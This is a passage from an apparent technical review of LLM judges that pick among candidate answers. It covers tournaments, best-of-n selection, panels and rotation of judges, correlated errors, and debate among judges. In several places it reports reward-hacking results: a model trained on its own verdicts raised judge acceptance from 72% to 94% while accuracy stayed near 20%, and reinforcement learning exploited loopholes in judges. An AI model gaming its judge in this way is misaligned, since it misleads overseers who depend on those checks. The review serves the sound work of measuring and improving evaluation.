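Surface polish does not fully explain why judges accept wrong answers. In one of Zhou's training experiments, a model learned from its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The wrong answers accepted after training were neatly laid out but had arithmetic errors. They were also shorter on average than those accepted before training, so a correction for length would not have caught them.

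A capable judge can detect more than plausibility, though. Zhou had several judges read programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, it accepted 88% of the working ones and 45% of the failing ones. The larger Qwen3-8B accepted 95% of the working programs and 26% of the failing ones. Neither judge could run the code, so the larger one evidently identified most of the failing programs just by reading them.

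### Sixteen programs for each problem

Zhou also tested how these errors affect selection without training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and then judged them one at a time. The selection rule picked one accepted program at random, so this was accept/reject selection, not a tournament. Hidden unit tests, which check a program's output on fixed inputs, showed whether the pick worked.

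Zhou's main measure is the judge–truth gap, which is the share of selected programs that the judge accepts minus the share that pass the tests. The middle column below is calculated from the other two.

| Programs per problem | Selected program passes the tests | Judge accepts the selected program | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 47% | 20 points |
| 16 | 29% | 88% | 59 points |

Much of the growth in the gap follows from the selection rule. The rule picks an accepted program whenever the pool has one, so going from one program to 16 raises the acceptance rate regardless of the judge's accuracy. With a perfect judge, though, every accepted program would work, so the gap would stay at zero.

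The test results show that fifteen extra programs per problem raised the success rate by only two points, so much of the extra computing was wasted. The judge also gives false assurance, because it approves 88% of a system's output when only 29% of it works.

The judge accepted working programs about twice as often as failing ones, so a gain of two points is surprisingly small. If every problem were equally hard, those acceptance rates would have raised success from about 30% to 46%, but difficulty presumably varied widely. Selection can change little on problems where a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, and when all 16 programs fail, every acceptance adds to the gap. The judge may also be worse at telling working programs from failing ones when they are for the same problem, as Landesberg found with chatbot answers.

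Other judges read the same 1,920 programs. With 16 programs per problem, the gap was 38 points for Qwen3-8B and 52 for Gemma-3-12B. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was −11 points with strict instructions and +72 with lenient ones. The gap therefore partly measures leniency. A judge with a small gap is not necessarily a good selector, because a judge that rejected every program would never have a positive gap.

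Results were similar for competition mathematics. Ministral-3-8B judged its own answers to 30 AIME problems, with 16 answers per problem, and the gap reached 35 points. This figure is rougher than the one for code because 21% of the answers broke off before the end and 32% had no readable final answer.

### Where larger pools stop helping

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exactly how far accept/reject selection can go. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ the chance that the judge accepts a correct candidate, and f the judge's false-positive rate, meaning the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then a = τp is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that the judge accepts it at all. If the system returns a random accepted candidate from a pool of n, and counts as failing when the judge accepts none, its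 chance of success is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor is the precision of acceptance, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the judge accepts at least one candidate. As the pool grows, the second factor soon approaches 1 but precision does not change, so success levels off at a/s.

Suppose 30% of answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then a is 0.27, s is 0.55 and the ceiling is 49%. The system succeeds 27% of the time with one candidate, 39% with two, 47% with four and 49% with eight. Adding more candidates after that barely helps, although the pool nearly always contains a correct answer.

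Another way to see the ceiling is in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, which is 2.25 for this judge, and it does so once, however many candidates there are. That helps little when the odds start very low:

| Share of answers correct | Ceiling on success | Pools of 64 with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | over 99% |
| 30% | 49% | over 99% |
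| 2% | 4% | 73% |

On the hardest question in the table, the pool probably contains a correct answer and the system almost always returns a wrong one.

Whether a tournament can exceed this ceiling depends on whether the judge's errors recur. A judge with these acceptance rates that chooses at random when it accepts or rejects both candidates picks the correct answer from a mixed pair with probability ½ + (τ − f)/2, or 75%. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a given candidate, every accepted candidate beats every rejected one, and the winner of a knockout is a random accepted candidate. On the hardest question, with 64 candidates, that winner is correct 4% of the time. If the judge made fresh errors in every match, at the same 75% accuracy, the winner would be correct 20% of the time, by the recursion given earlier.

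A low false-positive rate keeps the problem small until the pool grows large. Iyengar shows that, compared with a judge that never accepts a wrong answer, a judge with false-positive rate f lowers the success rate by at most n × f in a pool of n candidates. With f at 1% and eight candidates, the loss is at most eight percentage points.

### When the system returns the top score

Many systems return the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. For this rule, Iyengar proves that success tends towards the precision at the very top of the scale as the pool grows. With a limited number of score levels, the chance of success is

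Σ_b (R_b^n − R_{b−1}^n) × q_b,

where R_b is the share of candidates that score at level b or lower, and q_b is the share of candidates at level b that are correct. The difference in brackets is the chance that b is the best score in the pool.

A hypothetical judge gives each candidate one of three scores. It gives a low score to 65% of candidates, of which 12% are correct, and a high score to 30%, of which 67% are correct. The remaining 5% get the top score, but only 40% of those are correct, because the judge rates a few wrong answers above most right ones.

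| Candidates | Chance that the returned answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 8 | 56% |
| 16 | 52% |
| 64 | 41% |
| Unlimited | 40% |

A small pool rarely contains an answer that the judge gives a top score, so the system benefits mostly from avoiding low-scoring answers. As the pool grows, it nearly always contains a top-scoring answer, which the system returns. The selected answers would keep improving with pool size if the judge's top scores were its most reliable.

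Real scorers can behave either way. Iyengar used scores from Weaver, a system that combines many imperfect judges and reward models, to choose among answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was correct for 86% to 93% of problems with pools of 4 to 64, compared with about 81% for accept/reject selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for accept/reject selection with a single judge call per answer. Iyengar recommends using a small labelled sample of the actual task to choose the selection method.

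### Why hard questions fare worst

An accepted answer deserves less trust if the model needed many tries to produce it. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mining or Synthesis?*, though they were collecting mathematical solutions for training, not running tournaments. They grouped questions by how many attempts the model needed before an automatic checker had accepted at least one solution and rejected at least one, then asked human experts to examine a sample of the accepted ones. The experts judged 28% to be false positives when two attempts were enough, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Some of these may be lucky guesses, with a right final answer and broken reasoning. Two language models that examined the same solutions flagged far fewer, 24% and 13% in the hardest group.

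A long run of failures is a sign that p is low, and a lower p means lower precision even if τ and f stay the same. Precision can therefore fall even if the checker is no more lenient on hard questions. One judge in Iyengar's data, a language model checking software fixes, was more lenient on easy problems.

Another weakness of tournaments on hard questions is that they return a winner even when no answer in the pool is correct. Accept/reject selection can decline to answer, but it can also reject correct answers. When Iyengar applied a fixed acceptance threshold to a single attempt at each software problem, the judge rejected some working fixes, and the share of problems solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. But a refusal at least warns the user. The winner of a 16-candidate knockout has won four matches whether it is right or wrong, so its record is no evidence that it is right. To give a warning,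 a tournament needs an extra rule, such as PairJudge RM's double elimination of wrong solutions.

### Whether there is a best pool size

Sampling more answers is wasteful once the success rate levels off, and a falling rate is a reason to stop. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2025) studies when the rate falls, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In this model, answers are numbers, and the judge scores each one by how close it is to the judge's own target, which may differ from the truth.

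Suppose the truth is 0, and the answers follow a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 1. A single answer has an average squared error of 2. If the judge picks the answer nearest a target of −1, the error drops to about 0.5 with five candidates, because the choice moves towards the truth. With larger pools, the choice moves past the truth and the error climbs back towards 1. If the target is −0.1, the error keeps falling to about 0.01 as the pool grows. Extra candidates therefore keep helping when the judge is nearly accurate, but only up to a certain pool size when the judge is badly off.

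Halder and Pehlevan looked for the same pattern in language models, using pointwise scores. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral judge with a simple prompt chose among Llama-3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems, and the error was lowest at a finite pool size. They call this qualitative support for the theory, which is a fair description because a language model's answers are not points on a line.

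With a nearly ideal judge, the error fell slowly but almost steadily as the number of candidates, n, grew. According to Halder and Pehlevan, Llama-3-8B's error shrank in proportion to n^−0.187. At that rate, halving the error takes about 40 times as many candidates.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any particular shape for the judge's errors. In the paper, ε is the share of random answer pairs that a scorer puts in the wrong order, with half weight for wrongly called or missed ties. The bound on the win rate that best-of-n loses has two terms. The first shrinks as the pool size n grows, because good answers become easier to find, while the second grows as roughly n × ε × log(1/ε).

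The term grows because best-of-n can make any given answer up to n times as likely as in ordinary sampling. A kind of error found in one answer in a thousand appears in 1.6% of pools of 16 and 23% of pools of 256. If the scorer rates answers with this error above all others, one of them wins every pool in which the error appears.

Sriraman and Block propose returning a random candidate from a fixed top fraction of the pool instead of the single best. With a fraction of one eighth, the system would choose among the top eight of 64 candidates, or the top 100 of 800. Their bound for this rule does not get worse as the pool grows. The rule needs only a ranking, so a round-robin could use it, though their proof covers scores. However, if only one candidate in 64 is correct, the rule returns it at most one time in eight.

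An older experiment shows that selection accuracy can plateau early. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Llama-3-8B answered 128 competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The accuracy of the best selection method, out of majority voting and two methods that used a reward model, rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

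The correct answers were probably not just lucky guesses, so a better judge could have recognised some of them. The researchers read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier school problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases, including on problems the model rarely solved. The methods tested were from 2024, and none was a tournament.

### Which errors selection is likely to find

Even a judge's worst error does no harm unless the model writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with reinforcement learning against judges that had a reference answer. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. The product of the two rates, which they call exposure, predicted which kind the model would exploit first. The first kind exploited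 had the highest exposure in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

Exploitation in these runs occurred only on hard problems. On those problems, a worthless answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

The same product is a sensible first guess at what selection will find, even though selection does not reinforce anything. Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune their model to produce the worthless answers often enough to study. Before fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses were any of the 14 kinds, so a pool of 64 would contain one about 0.7% of the time. Ordinary sampling is much more likely to produce mistakes the model makes naturally, such as the 126 inches in the hexagon problem.

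Better models may make more convincing mistakes. Iyengar found that a standard set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Reward models showed a milder version of this. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the threshold for each Llama so that correct answers from both passed equally often. A general rise in scores like this cancels out in a tournament among one model's answers.

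### Tournaments with more candidates

Guan and Du provide the best evidence for larger tournaments. They ran theirs with every pool size from 1 to 16, and accuracy improved with more candidates. In several cases, the tournament's lead over majority voting and accept/reject selection also widened. The last two columns below are calculated from their breakdown of failures with 16 candidates.

| Test and model writing the answers | Accuracy, 8 candidates | Accuracy, 16 candidates | Pools of 16 with a correct answer | Correct pick when there was one |
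|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| AIME, GPT-5.2 | 82.7% | 85.3% | 86.7% | 98% |
| Harvard–MIT, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 59.1% | 65.6% | 90% |
| Harvard–MIT, GPT-5.2 | 39.8% | 41.9% | 43.0% | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.7% | 52.0% | 65.7% | 79% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 15.3% | 28.0% | 55% |
| Legal chess moves, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
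| Legal chess moves, GPT-5.2 | 70.0% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 89% |

Accuracy rose in all eight rows, though some gains were tiny, such as GPT-5.2's gain of one question out of 300 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the mathematics tests, most remaining failures came from pools with no correct answer, where a better judge could not have helped. But on Humanity's Last Exam, the tournament with GPT-5.2 also often passed over correct answers. There was no correct answer in 72% of the pools, and when there was one, it won only slightly more than half the time.

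That 55% could have arisen without deceptive answers. Guan and Du's judges picked the correct answer in 78% of mixed matches on these questions. If a pool of 16 has only one correct candidate, it must win four matches in a row. Even with errors spread evenly, it would do so only 37% of the time. A few correct candidates per pool would be enough to raise that figure to 55%.

Sixteen candidates also make only four rounds, which may be too few for a rare deceptive answer to take over. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tests up to 128 candidates, using the comparison method of Singh and colleagues on answers to Harvard–MIT problems from the open model gpt-oss-20b. Going from 8 to 128 candidates brought modest gains, but the gap to perfect selection grew from about 6 points to 11. Accuracy levelled off as the system did more judging but did not collapse, much as with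 the older methods. The plateau need not be final, since with 128 candidates the paper's own selection method peaked 8 points above a rival method by Kwok and colleagues.

Base accuracy explains part of the contrast with Zhou's programs, where 16 candidates gained two points. GPT-5.2 named a legal chess move 57% of the time with one try, while Qwen3-1.7B's programs worked 27% of the time. A benchmark's reputation for difficulty is a poor guide to the size of the judge–truth gap. In Zhou's training experiments, one model had a gap of 74 points on school mathematics when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. With reasoning, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap was 9 points on a variant of the same test. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because acceptance can't exceed 100%, so the gap must be small when a model is usually right.

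The judge's skill matters too, but average skill alone doesn't determine the result. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rates on Zhou's programs correspond to 85% accuracy by the formula for mixed pairs, which is well within the range of Guan and Du's judges. It still had a gap of 38 points.

The share of deceptive answers is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on the model, the judge and the question together. A developer with some labelled questions can check for deceptive answers by comparing the judge's accuracy on mixed pairs in the first round with its accuracy in later rounds. If accuracy falls in later rounds on the same question, that suggests deceptive answers are surviving, as in the earlier worked example.

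## Using several judges or rotating them

A deceptive answer can win round after round because the same judge makes the same mistake about it each time. Another judge might not make that mistake, so a system can use a panel or rotate its judges. In a panel, several judges compare the same two candidates and the majority decides the match. In a rotation, the judge changes between matches or rounds. Each match still has only one judge, so rotation needs no more judge calls than a tournament with a single judge.

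Larger panels take more compute. *From What to Why* (2025) describes a system that chooses conditions for chemical reactions. The system uses a knockout to cut 5,000 sets of conditions to 50. A panel of AI agents votes on every match, and the agents' combined confidence breaks ties. The knockout takes 4,950 matches, so each extra agent adds 4,950 verdicts.

### Three judges and one deceptive answer

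Suppose a deceptive answer beats a correct one 80% of the time under one judge and 30% of the time under each of two others. If the system picks a judge at random for each match, the deceptive answer's chance of winning is the average:

(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.47.

If all three judges vote independently, the deceptive answer needs at least two votes to win. It gets all three with probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072. It gets the easily fooled judge's vote and exactly one other with probability 0.8 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.336, and only the other two votes with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018. It therefore wins with probability of about 0.43, and each comparison takes three times as many judge calls as it would with one judge.

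Both figures are below 0.5. By the earlier recursion, a rare type of wrong answer spreads among the survivors when this figure is above 0.5. The table uses these judges in the earlier worked example, where half the answers are correct, 45% are plainly wrong and 5% are deceptive. Every judge rejects a plainly wrong answer 90% of the time when it is paired with a correct or deceptive one.

| Who judges | Calls per match | Correct winner, 8 candidates | Correct winner, 64 candidates |
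|---|---|---|---|
| The easily fooled judge alone | 1 | 77% | 42% |
| Random rotation among the three | 1 | 89% | 93% |
| Majority of the three | 3 | 93% | 96% |
| One of the better judges alone | 1 | 93% | 99% |
| Random rotation, all three easily fooled | 1 | 77% | 42% |
| Majority, all three easily fooled | 3 | 73% | 20% |

Rotating judges gives most of the panel's benefit for a third of the price. But one of the better judges alone does at least as well as the panel, so mixing judges mainly protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is easily fooled. A developer with enough labelled questions to find out should use the better judge alone.

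If all three judges are easily fooled, rotation changes nothing, because each judge gives the deceptive answer the same 80% chance of winning. A majority vote raises that chance to 90%, because when one judge gets the match right, the other two usually outvote it. If only two of the three are easily fooled, the deceptive answer still wins 74% of matches under a majority vote, which amplifies whatever most of the judges favor, and 63% under rotation, which averages the judges' chances of picking it.

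The way a system rotates its judges also matters. If each match gets a random judge, a deceptive answer may happen to get the easily fooled judge several times. If the three judges instead take turns judging whole rounds, every winner has to get past all of them. With 64 candidates and two full cycles of the three judges, the chance of a correct winner is 96% if the easily fooled judge goes first in each cycle, and 94% if it goes last, because no better judge is left to catch its mistakes in the final round.

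### How many independent votes a panel holds

The 0.43 for the panel holds only if the judges' errors are independent, meaning that when one judge gets a match wrong, the others are no more likely to get it wrong too. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the classic argument for majority voting, also assumes this. Guan and Du, whose system takes votes by aspect, acknowledge that shared errors among language models limit how far the theorem applies.

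A formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into a number of effective votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The n judges count as n votes if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but as only one vote if they always err together (ρ = 1). Adding judges can't raise n_eff above 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.39 limits a panel of any size to about 2.6 effective votes.

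That limit comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time.

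Some of those items are ambiguous, so the judges may share an arguable reading rather than a mistake. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth about two votes on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, which is much closer to a tournament match. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs, and its best member was right on 95.5%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy didn't close the gap.

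*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) also used RewardBench pairs. Its main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The paper also tested three of the strongest commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Although these models came from different companies, they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

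*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models, each with three prompts, whether a product description supported a claim such as "colour: silver".

| Judges | Task | Error correlation | Effective votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models | Relation between sentences | 0.39 | 2.18 | Kohli |
| The same 9 models | Answer pairs | 0.44 | 1.99 | Kohli |
| 5 open models, 2 prompts each | Answer pairs | 0.21 | 3.51 | Hossain and colleagues |
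| 3 commercial models | Answer pairs | 0.56 | 1.41 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 6 commercial and 5 open models | Answer pairs | 0.19 | 3.83 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 7 models, 3 prompts each | Product claims | 0.36 | 2.6 | Scarinci and colleagues |

Choosing judges from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kohli's main test, the errors of two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Scarinci and colleagues found a larger difference, 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But they used only one model per family, so the 0.53 is the correlation between one model's errors under different prompts. This is good evidence against building a panel from one model with reworded prompts. With three votes, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8%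 of the time, and one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time.

Their full panel also beat its best member, 95.0% to 92.1%, which Kohli's did not. Part of that lead comes from how they made the answer key. When the panel agreed with a listing's existing label, they accepted the label without a human check, so the panel was right by definition in 89% of cases. An expert checked 400 of these cases and overturned 3%, so the key is fairly accurate, but it favours the panel over any single judge.

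### Why effective votes do not predict accuracy

Hossain and colleagues warn that n_eff, the effective number of votes, measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. One reason is that weak judges make many errors that other judges don't share, which lowers the correlation between judges' errors and raises n_eff. The ten open judges had more than twice as many effective votes as the three commercial ones, but on the 400 pairs that both panels judged, their majority was right 60% of the time (counting ties as wrong), compared with 93% for the commercial panel.

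Another reason is that the pattern of shared errors matters. Suppose three judges are each wrong about 30% of matches. If they are always wrong about the same matches, their errors have a correlation of 1 and the majority is wrong 30% of the time. If instead exactly two judges are wrong whenever any judge is, with each pair equally likely, each judge still errs in 30% of matches, but the majority is wrong in 45% because the two wrong judges always outvote the third. The majority is wrong more often even though the correlation has dropped to 0.29 and the panel's effective votes have nearly doubled, from 1 to 1.9.

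Something similar happened on PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of answer pairs, where the three commercial judges were right 71% of the time on average but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding three more commercial judges and the open ones raised the majority vote's accuracy to 71%, about the same as the average for the original three judges individually.

A developer who wants to know whether a panel helps should therefore test its majority on labelled matches, including some from later rounds.

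### What extra votes do for selection

Iyengar used eight language-model judges to measure how extra votes affect accept/reject selection. In one version, a single judge picked at random reads each answer, which is close to rotation. In the other, each answer gets nine such votes and the majority decides, so at least one judge votes more than once.

On MATH-500, taking the majority of nine judge calls was no real improvement over a single call. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. A call to a randomly chosen judge accepts such an answer at least 75% of the time, and a majority of nine calls accepts it at least 95% of the time. Over the whole set, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. Acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.84 with one call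 and by 1.79 with nine. The share of problems solved changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, depending on the pool size.

On GPQA, by contrast, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The same judges and voting rule had made no difference on MATH-500. Iyengar proves that with a large pool, extra calls lower the success rate whenever they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. This was true of 61% of MATH-500 problems, while on 86% of GPQA problems nine calls improved the success rate in the large-pool limit.

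Even where extra votes help, the money might be better spent on more candidates. Iyengar also compared ways of spending a fixed budget when one judge call costs as much as one more candidate. On GPQA, the success rate was 3.8 points below the best choice when always using nine calls and 2.6 points below it when always using one. On MATH-500, the gaps were 1.7 and 0.1 points, respectively.

A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if every judge does. Zhou applied it to the programs written by Qwen3-1.7B, with that model, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B as judges. 16.4% of wrong programs passed all three judges, compared with the 7% expected if the judges' errors were independent. That is still lower than the 26% that Qwen3-8B accepted alone, but requiring a unanimous vote also rejects more working programs.

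Requiring all the judges to agree worked much worse after training. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts in three runs. In the mildest run, the share of its wrong answers accepted by a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges rose from 44% to 55%. The panel accepted only 64% of the correct answers, so its approval did little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. Across the three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. When Zhou then used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers passing all three judges rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that had no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers.

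The one-in-six figure is the better guide to tournaments because selection doesn't change the model, but it too measures separate verdicts rather than comparisons between answers.

Zhou also proves a general result about voting rules. The proof assumes that all judges respond to the same impression of plausibility, that a more plausible answer is always at least as likely to be accepted, and that any other errors are independent. Under these assumptions, no voting rule can reject an answer so plausible that every judge accepts it, unless the rule sometimes counts an acceptance against the answer. Similarly, in a tournament, if every judge prefers the deceptive answer, it wins under any sensible vote and any rotation. The proof's weak point is its assumption that judges share one impression of plausibility. The GPQA results suggest that real judges also make individual mistakes, which are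 the kind a vote can correct.

### Judges that confer before deciding

The judges in the panels so far voted separately. They could instead discuss a match before voting, so that one judge can point out what another missed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Judging with Many Minds*, using a judge and a critic. The judge scores both answers, the critic challenges the scores, and the judge then keeps or revises them, for up to three rounds.

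Ma and colleagues measured bias by making changes that shouldn't affect the verdict and counting how often it stayed the same. They swapped the two answers, padded one, or told the judge that most people preferred one. The first round of debate made the judges less consistent in every pairing tested, and later rounds didn't restore their consistency. With DeepSeek-V3 as both judge and critic, the share of MT-Bench verdicts unchanged by a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5% in the first round, and the share unchanged by padding fell from 74.6% to 68.7%.

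Some of this may not be bias. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree, and a debate gives the judge more chances to change its verdict for no good reason. The measure counts every changed verdict, including those that would have changed if the same prompt had been sent again. More noise would still harm a tournament, but much less than a stronger bias towards padded answers would.

A different arrangement avoided most of the loss. Several models judged the match separately, and another model read their verdicts and either chose one or wrote its own. This final model's consistency was, on average, within about two points of a single judge's. When GPT-4o-mini read four models' verdicts, its consistency after the answers swapped places rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on one of the two datasets.

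Debate also helped when Ma and colleagues used a critic model altered so that the order of the answers could not influence it. GPT-4o-mini's consistency on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped rose from 79.3% alone to 81.7% after one round with this critic and 83.1% after three. So a good critic can improve a judge, but letting ordinary judges debate before they vote risks losing whatever independence their votes had.

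### Which differences between judges rotation cancels

The best-known argument for rotating judges comes from work on ranking models by their average benchmark scores. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that some judges are lenient and others strict. On MT-Bench, for example, a Qwen judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers an average of 7.96 out of 10, while Gemini 3 Flash gave them 9.62. Adding questions doesn't remove the effect of such differences on a model's average, but using each judge equally often does, because the lenient and strict scores then balance out.

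Zhu and colleagues compared ways of using five judge calls per question to rank five models, and measured how often each method's top model differed from the one favoured by the full set of verdicts. The two differed in 51% of trials with a single judge, 33% with a random judge for each answer, 27% when all five judges read the same answer, and 20% when each of five answers went to a different judge. The last method does best because it balances the judges and samples more answers.

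Very little of this carries over to a tournament. Leniency doesn't affect a pairwise verdict, because a lenient judge rates both candidates higher and the difference stays the same. In best-of-n with pointwise scores, rotation could even do harm. If each candidate went to a different judge, the highest score would often go to whichever candidate Gemini scored. Rotation works for a benchmark because differences between judges average out over each model's many answers, but a candidate in a pool is a single answer.

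Pairwise verdicts still reflect differences in how particular judges treat particular candidates. One such difference is the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, which ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Panels with other mixes of families changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes compared with a panel balanced across the four families. More than half of these judges' verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, so the panel's makeup might matter less with stronger judges.

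Rotating evenly among judge families would spread this favouritism around when several models supply the candidates. If one model wrote the whole pool, the family bonus cancels, and rotation helps only if the judges disagree about features that vary within the pool. Elaboration is one such feature, but thirteen of the fifteen judges in Xu and colleagues' Moon experiment favoured it, with an average bonus of about +0.5 across all fifteen. Rotating among all of them would leave roughly that average in place. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had almost no bonus, so one well-chosen judge would again have been better than the mixture.

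Zhu and colleagues say much the same about their own method, which removes each judge's departure from the panel's average but leaves in the result any bias that the whole panel shares. Their reference ranking came from the same five judges, so the experiment couldn't have detected a shared bias.

A system could choose judges to suit each question instead of rotating them. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a method that selects and weights judges separately for each input. On all six combinations of task and quality measure, the method's scores agreed with human ratings more closely than those of fixed panels or the best single judge. This result concerns scoring, so it doesn't show whether the method would pick better winners.

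No published experiment seems to compare rotating judges with a fixed judge in a tournament that selects answers. The nearest case is a system in *Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) that tries to guess a scientific paper's main idea from its reference list. Four models each propose five ideas, and the proposals compete in Swiss tournaments, where proposals with similar records meet and none is eliminated after one loss. No model judges its own proposals, so the available judges change from match to match.

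The winning ideas matched the real paper 36% of the time, 2.4 times as often as those of the best single model. But the system also drew on more candidates and let the models revise their proposals after other models reviewed them, so the gain is weak evidence about the effect of changing judges. To isolate that effect, someone would need to run the same pools through the same brackets with one judge, with a rotation and with a panel, on questions whose answers are known.

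## Changing what the judge does in each comparison

If every available judge prefers the same deceptive answer, voting among them or rotating them will not reject it. A developer can still change how a judge reaches its verdict. The judge can vote on several narrow criteria instead of one broad question, assess each answer alone before comparing them, work out its own answer first, or read a critic's objections. Researchers have tested the narrow criteria in a tournament. The evidence for the other changes comes from single pairs of answers, accept/reject verdicts, best-of-n selection by score, and reinforcement learning.

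### Voting on separate criteria

A judge asked which of two solutions is better must decide what "better" means, and it may give a neat layout as much weight as a missing step. Guan and Du have the judge answer five narrower questions in every match. For mathematics problems, two questions concern general correctness (the judge summarises for one and looks for mistakes for the other), and the other three concern domain knowledge, edge cases and unit conversions. The judge answers each question with the solutions in both orders, and the candidate with more votes advances. When it compared the two solutions to the circle problem, the judge favoured the correct answer, 56, on four questions and had no preference on the one about units.

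The table compares this vote with a knockout in which the judge only picks the better solution, once or five times per match. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote eight candidates per problem, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash judged them. The last row gives a chess engine's evaluation of the chosen move, in pawns.

| Test | Majority vote | Generic question, once | Generic question, five times | Five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
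| AIME | 96.7% | 94.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Harvard–MIT tournament | 50.5% | 47.3% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0% | 42.7% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Legal chess moves | 99.0% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Strong chess moves | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.093 | 0.166 |

The generic knockout did worse than a majority vote on four of the five tests, even with five questions per match. Judging by the five criteria did better than the majority vote on four tests and better than the generic knockout on all five. With GPT-5.2's solutions, the generic knockout did worse than the majority vote on only two tests, and judging by the five criteria did best on all five.

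Extra votes explain little of the gain from using five criteria. Across both models and all five tests, asking the generic question five times closed 9% to 37% of the gap between asking it once and using the criteria. The criteria also work better when the judge compares answers than when it assesses each one separately. When the judge used the same five criteria to approve or reject each Humanity's Last Exam answer, the answer with the most approvals was right 46.3% of the time, less often than the majority answer.

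The question put to the judge also mattered more than the bracket format. On legal chess moves with GPT-5.2, replacing the generic question with the five criteria raised accuracy from 59.3% to 70.0%. Switching to a double-elimination bracket, where a candidate drops out only after two losses, raised it further to 72.3% but took about twice as many matches.

Guan and Du credit the variety of the criteria, and accuracy did rise as they added more of them. But some of the criteria ask directly about correctness, whereas asking which answer is "better" does not, and this difference could also explain the gain. A knockout with five votes on one careful question about correctness would separate the two explanations. Because one model casts all five votes, a gap in its knowledge can make it vote wrongly on every criterion.

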